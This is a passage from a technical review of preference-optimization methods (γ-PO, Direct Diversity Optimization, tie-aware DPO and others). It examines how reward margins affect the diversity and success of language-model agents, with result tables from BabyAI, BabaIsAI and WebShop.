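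Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, do the reverse for near-ties. Their method, γ-PO, gives each pair a target margin that increases with the model's current margin. In a Mistral model they trained on UltraFeedback, most margins were close to zero. Inflation could matter a great deal if people were equally divided on those pairs, but the margins came from the model's own token probabilities, so they do not measure how people would vote.

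Rho compared MADPO with IPO and β-DPO, and Sun and colleagues also tested label smoothing and fixed target margins, but the main results of both studies include only win rates and other quality scores. Shi, Land and colleagues tracked next-token entropy under IPO in the experiments described earlier. It rose and then fell, just as it did under DPO, so IPO's finite target did not prevent the later fall.

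### Direct Diversity Optimization

If success is all that matters, the accurate margin between two successful solutions is zero. In *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) used tasks with more than one successful solution to train the odds between good answers directly. They studied agents that navigate a small grid world (BabyAI), solve puzzles by changing the rules (BabaIsAI) or shop on a simulated website (WebShop).

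Direct Diversity Optimization (DDO) uses training data built from successful runs. A larger model tried alternative actions from intermediate states in those runs, producing several branches from the same state, each labelled as a success or a failure. DDO keeps the ordinary DPO loss for pairs of a success and a failure. For two successful branches, it sets target odds by raising their reference probabilities to a power κ between 0 and 1. If the reference policy favors one branch by 4 to 1, κ = 1 keeps those odds, κ = 0.5 reduces them to 2 to 1, and κ = 0 makes the branches equally likely.

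All trained versions of Qwen3-1.7B in the table started from the same SFT model and used the same branches. Coverage is the effective number of different successful solutions divided by the number of attempts, averaged over the three tasks. Tie-aware DPO adds a tie as a possible outcome, and a tie is most likely when the implicit margin is zero. The sampling temperature was 0.6 except in the last row.

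| Method | Success | Coverage | Coverage divided by success |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 66% | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| DPO | 68% | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Tie-aware DPO, Rao-Kupper | 65% | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Tie-aware DPO, Davidson | 60% | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| DDO, κ = 0.5 | 76% | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| DPO, temperature 1.5 | 67% | 0.33 | 0.49 |

DPO reduced coverage, and allowing for ties barely restored it. This is evidence against the idea that false distinctions between good solutions caused the loss. However, the tie-aware models also succeeded less often, which lowers coverage by itself. The last column roughly adjusts for this, and on that measure the Davidson version recovered most of the loss. But the adjustment favors models with fewer successes, because they have fewer chances to repeat a solution, so the evidence is mixed.

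In Ko and colleagues' results, raising DPO's sampling temperature from 0.6 to 1.5 lowered its success rate by only one percentage point and raised its coverage above the SFT model's. They nevertheless say that a higher temperature recovers coverage by sacrificing success. At 1.5, DDO's clearest advantage over DPO was its higher success rate.

Changing the target odds had a visible effect on BabyAI:

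| Method | Success | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 82% | 0.41 |
| DPO | 84% | 0.36 |
| DDO, κ = 1 | 90% | 0.39 |
| DDO, κ = 0.5 | 92% | 0.45 |
| DDO, κ = 0 | 87% | 0.42 |

With κ = 1, the target of the loss is unchanged odds between successful branches, which corresponds to a zero reward margin. Coverage was then 0.03 higher than under DPO but still below the SFT level. It exceeded the SFT level only at lower κ, when DDO favored branches that the reference policy rarely chose. Like MARA, DDO gained most of its variety by adding margins that favored rare solutions.

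Ko and colleagues also tested β at 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0. Averaged over BabyAI and BabaIsAI, coverage was nearly unchanged and success changed only slightly. β has a different role in DDO's target-odds loss, so these results may not be evidence against a simple link between margins and diversity.

For two successful branches, DDO compares the target probability σ(β · m_target) with the model's σ(β · m_model), where m is the change in log-odds from the reference policy. For any β, the loss is smallest when m_model equals m_target. In the example with odds of 4 to 1 and κ = 0.5, the target probability is 48% at β = 0.1 and 33% at β = 1, but the best policy has odds of 2 to 1 in both cases. β only changes how sharply the loss rises as m_model moves away from m_target.

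Given this loss, coverage should therefore stay stable across values of β, even if reward margins strongly affect diversity elsewhere. For pairs of a success and a failure, β does affect how far the log-odds move before the gradient fades, so the result is mild evidence that a wider margin between good and bad solutions does not narrow the range of good ones.

### Comparison of the offline experiments

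None of the interventions in the table sets each pair's margin to the log-odds of people's votes. The changes are relative to DPO unless the first column gives another comparison.

| Intervention | What stayed fixed | Change in diversity | Change in quality | Remaining confound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPL on mathematics | SFT model, pairs, β | 10% to 17% more distinct answers | Better on hard problems with many attempts, worse on most easier ones | Flattens the reference policy |
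| SPL on four other models | Starting models, pairs | Up 1.8 to 3.8 points on three models, down 0.8 on one | Down 0.01 to 1.09 points | Uncertain tuning, flattens the reference policy |
| QEMPO, λ from 1,000 to 100 | Starting model, pairs, form of loss | Up 1.8 points | Almost unchanged | Training stopped far from the optimum |
| Forward instead of reverse KL | Base model, pairs | Entropy up 6% | Preference accuracy down from 67% to 54% | The model learned less from the preferences |
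| Tie-aware DPO | SFT model, branches | Coverage up by at most 0.01 | Success down 3 to 8 percentage points | Coverage depends on success |
| DDO, κ from 1 to 0.5 | SFT model, branches, β | Coverage up 0.06 on BabyAI | Success up 2 percentage points | Adds margins in favor of rare solutions |
| DDO, β from 0.1 to 1.0 | SFT model, branches, target odds | Almost none | Slight | β does not change the target odds |
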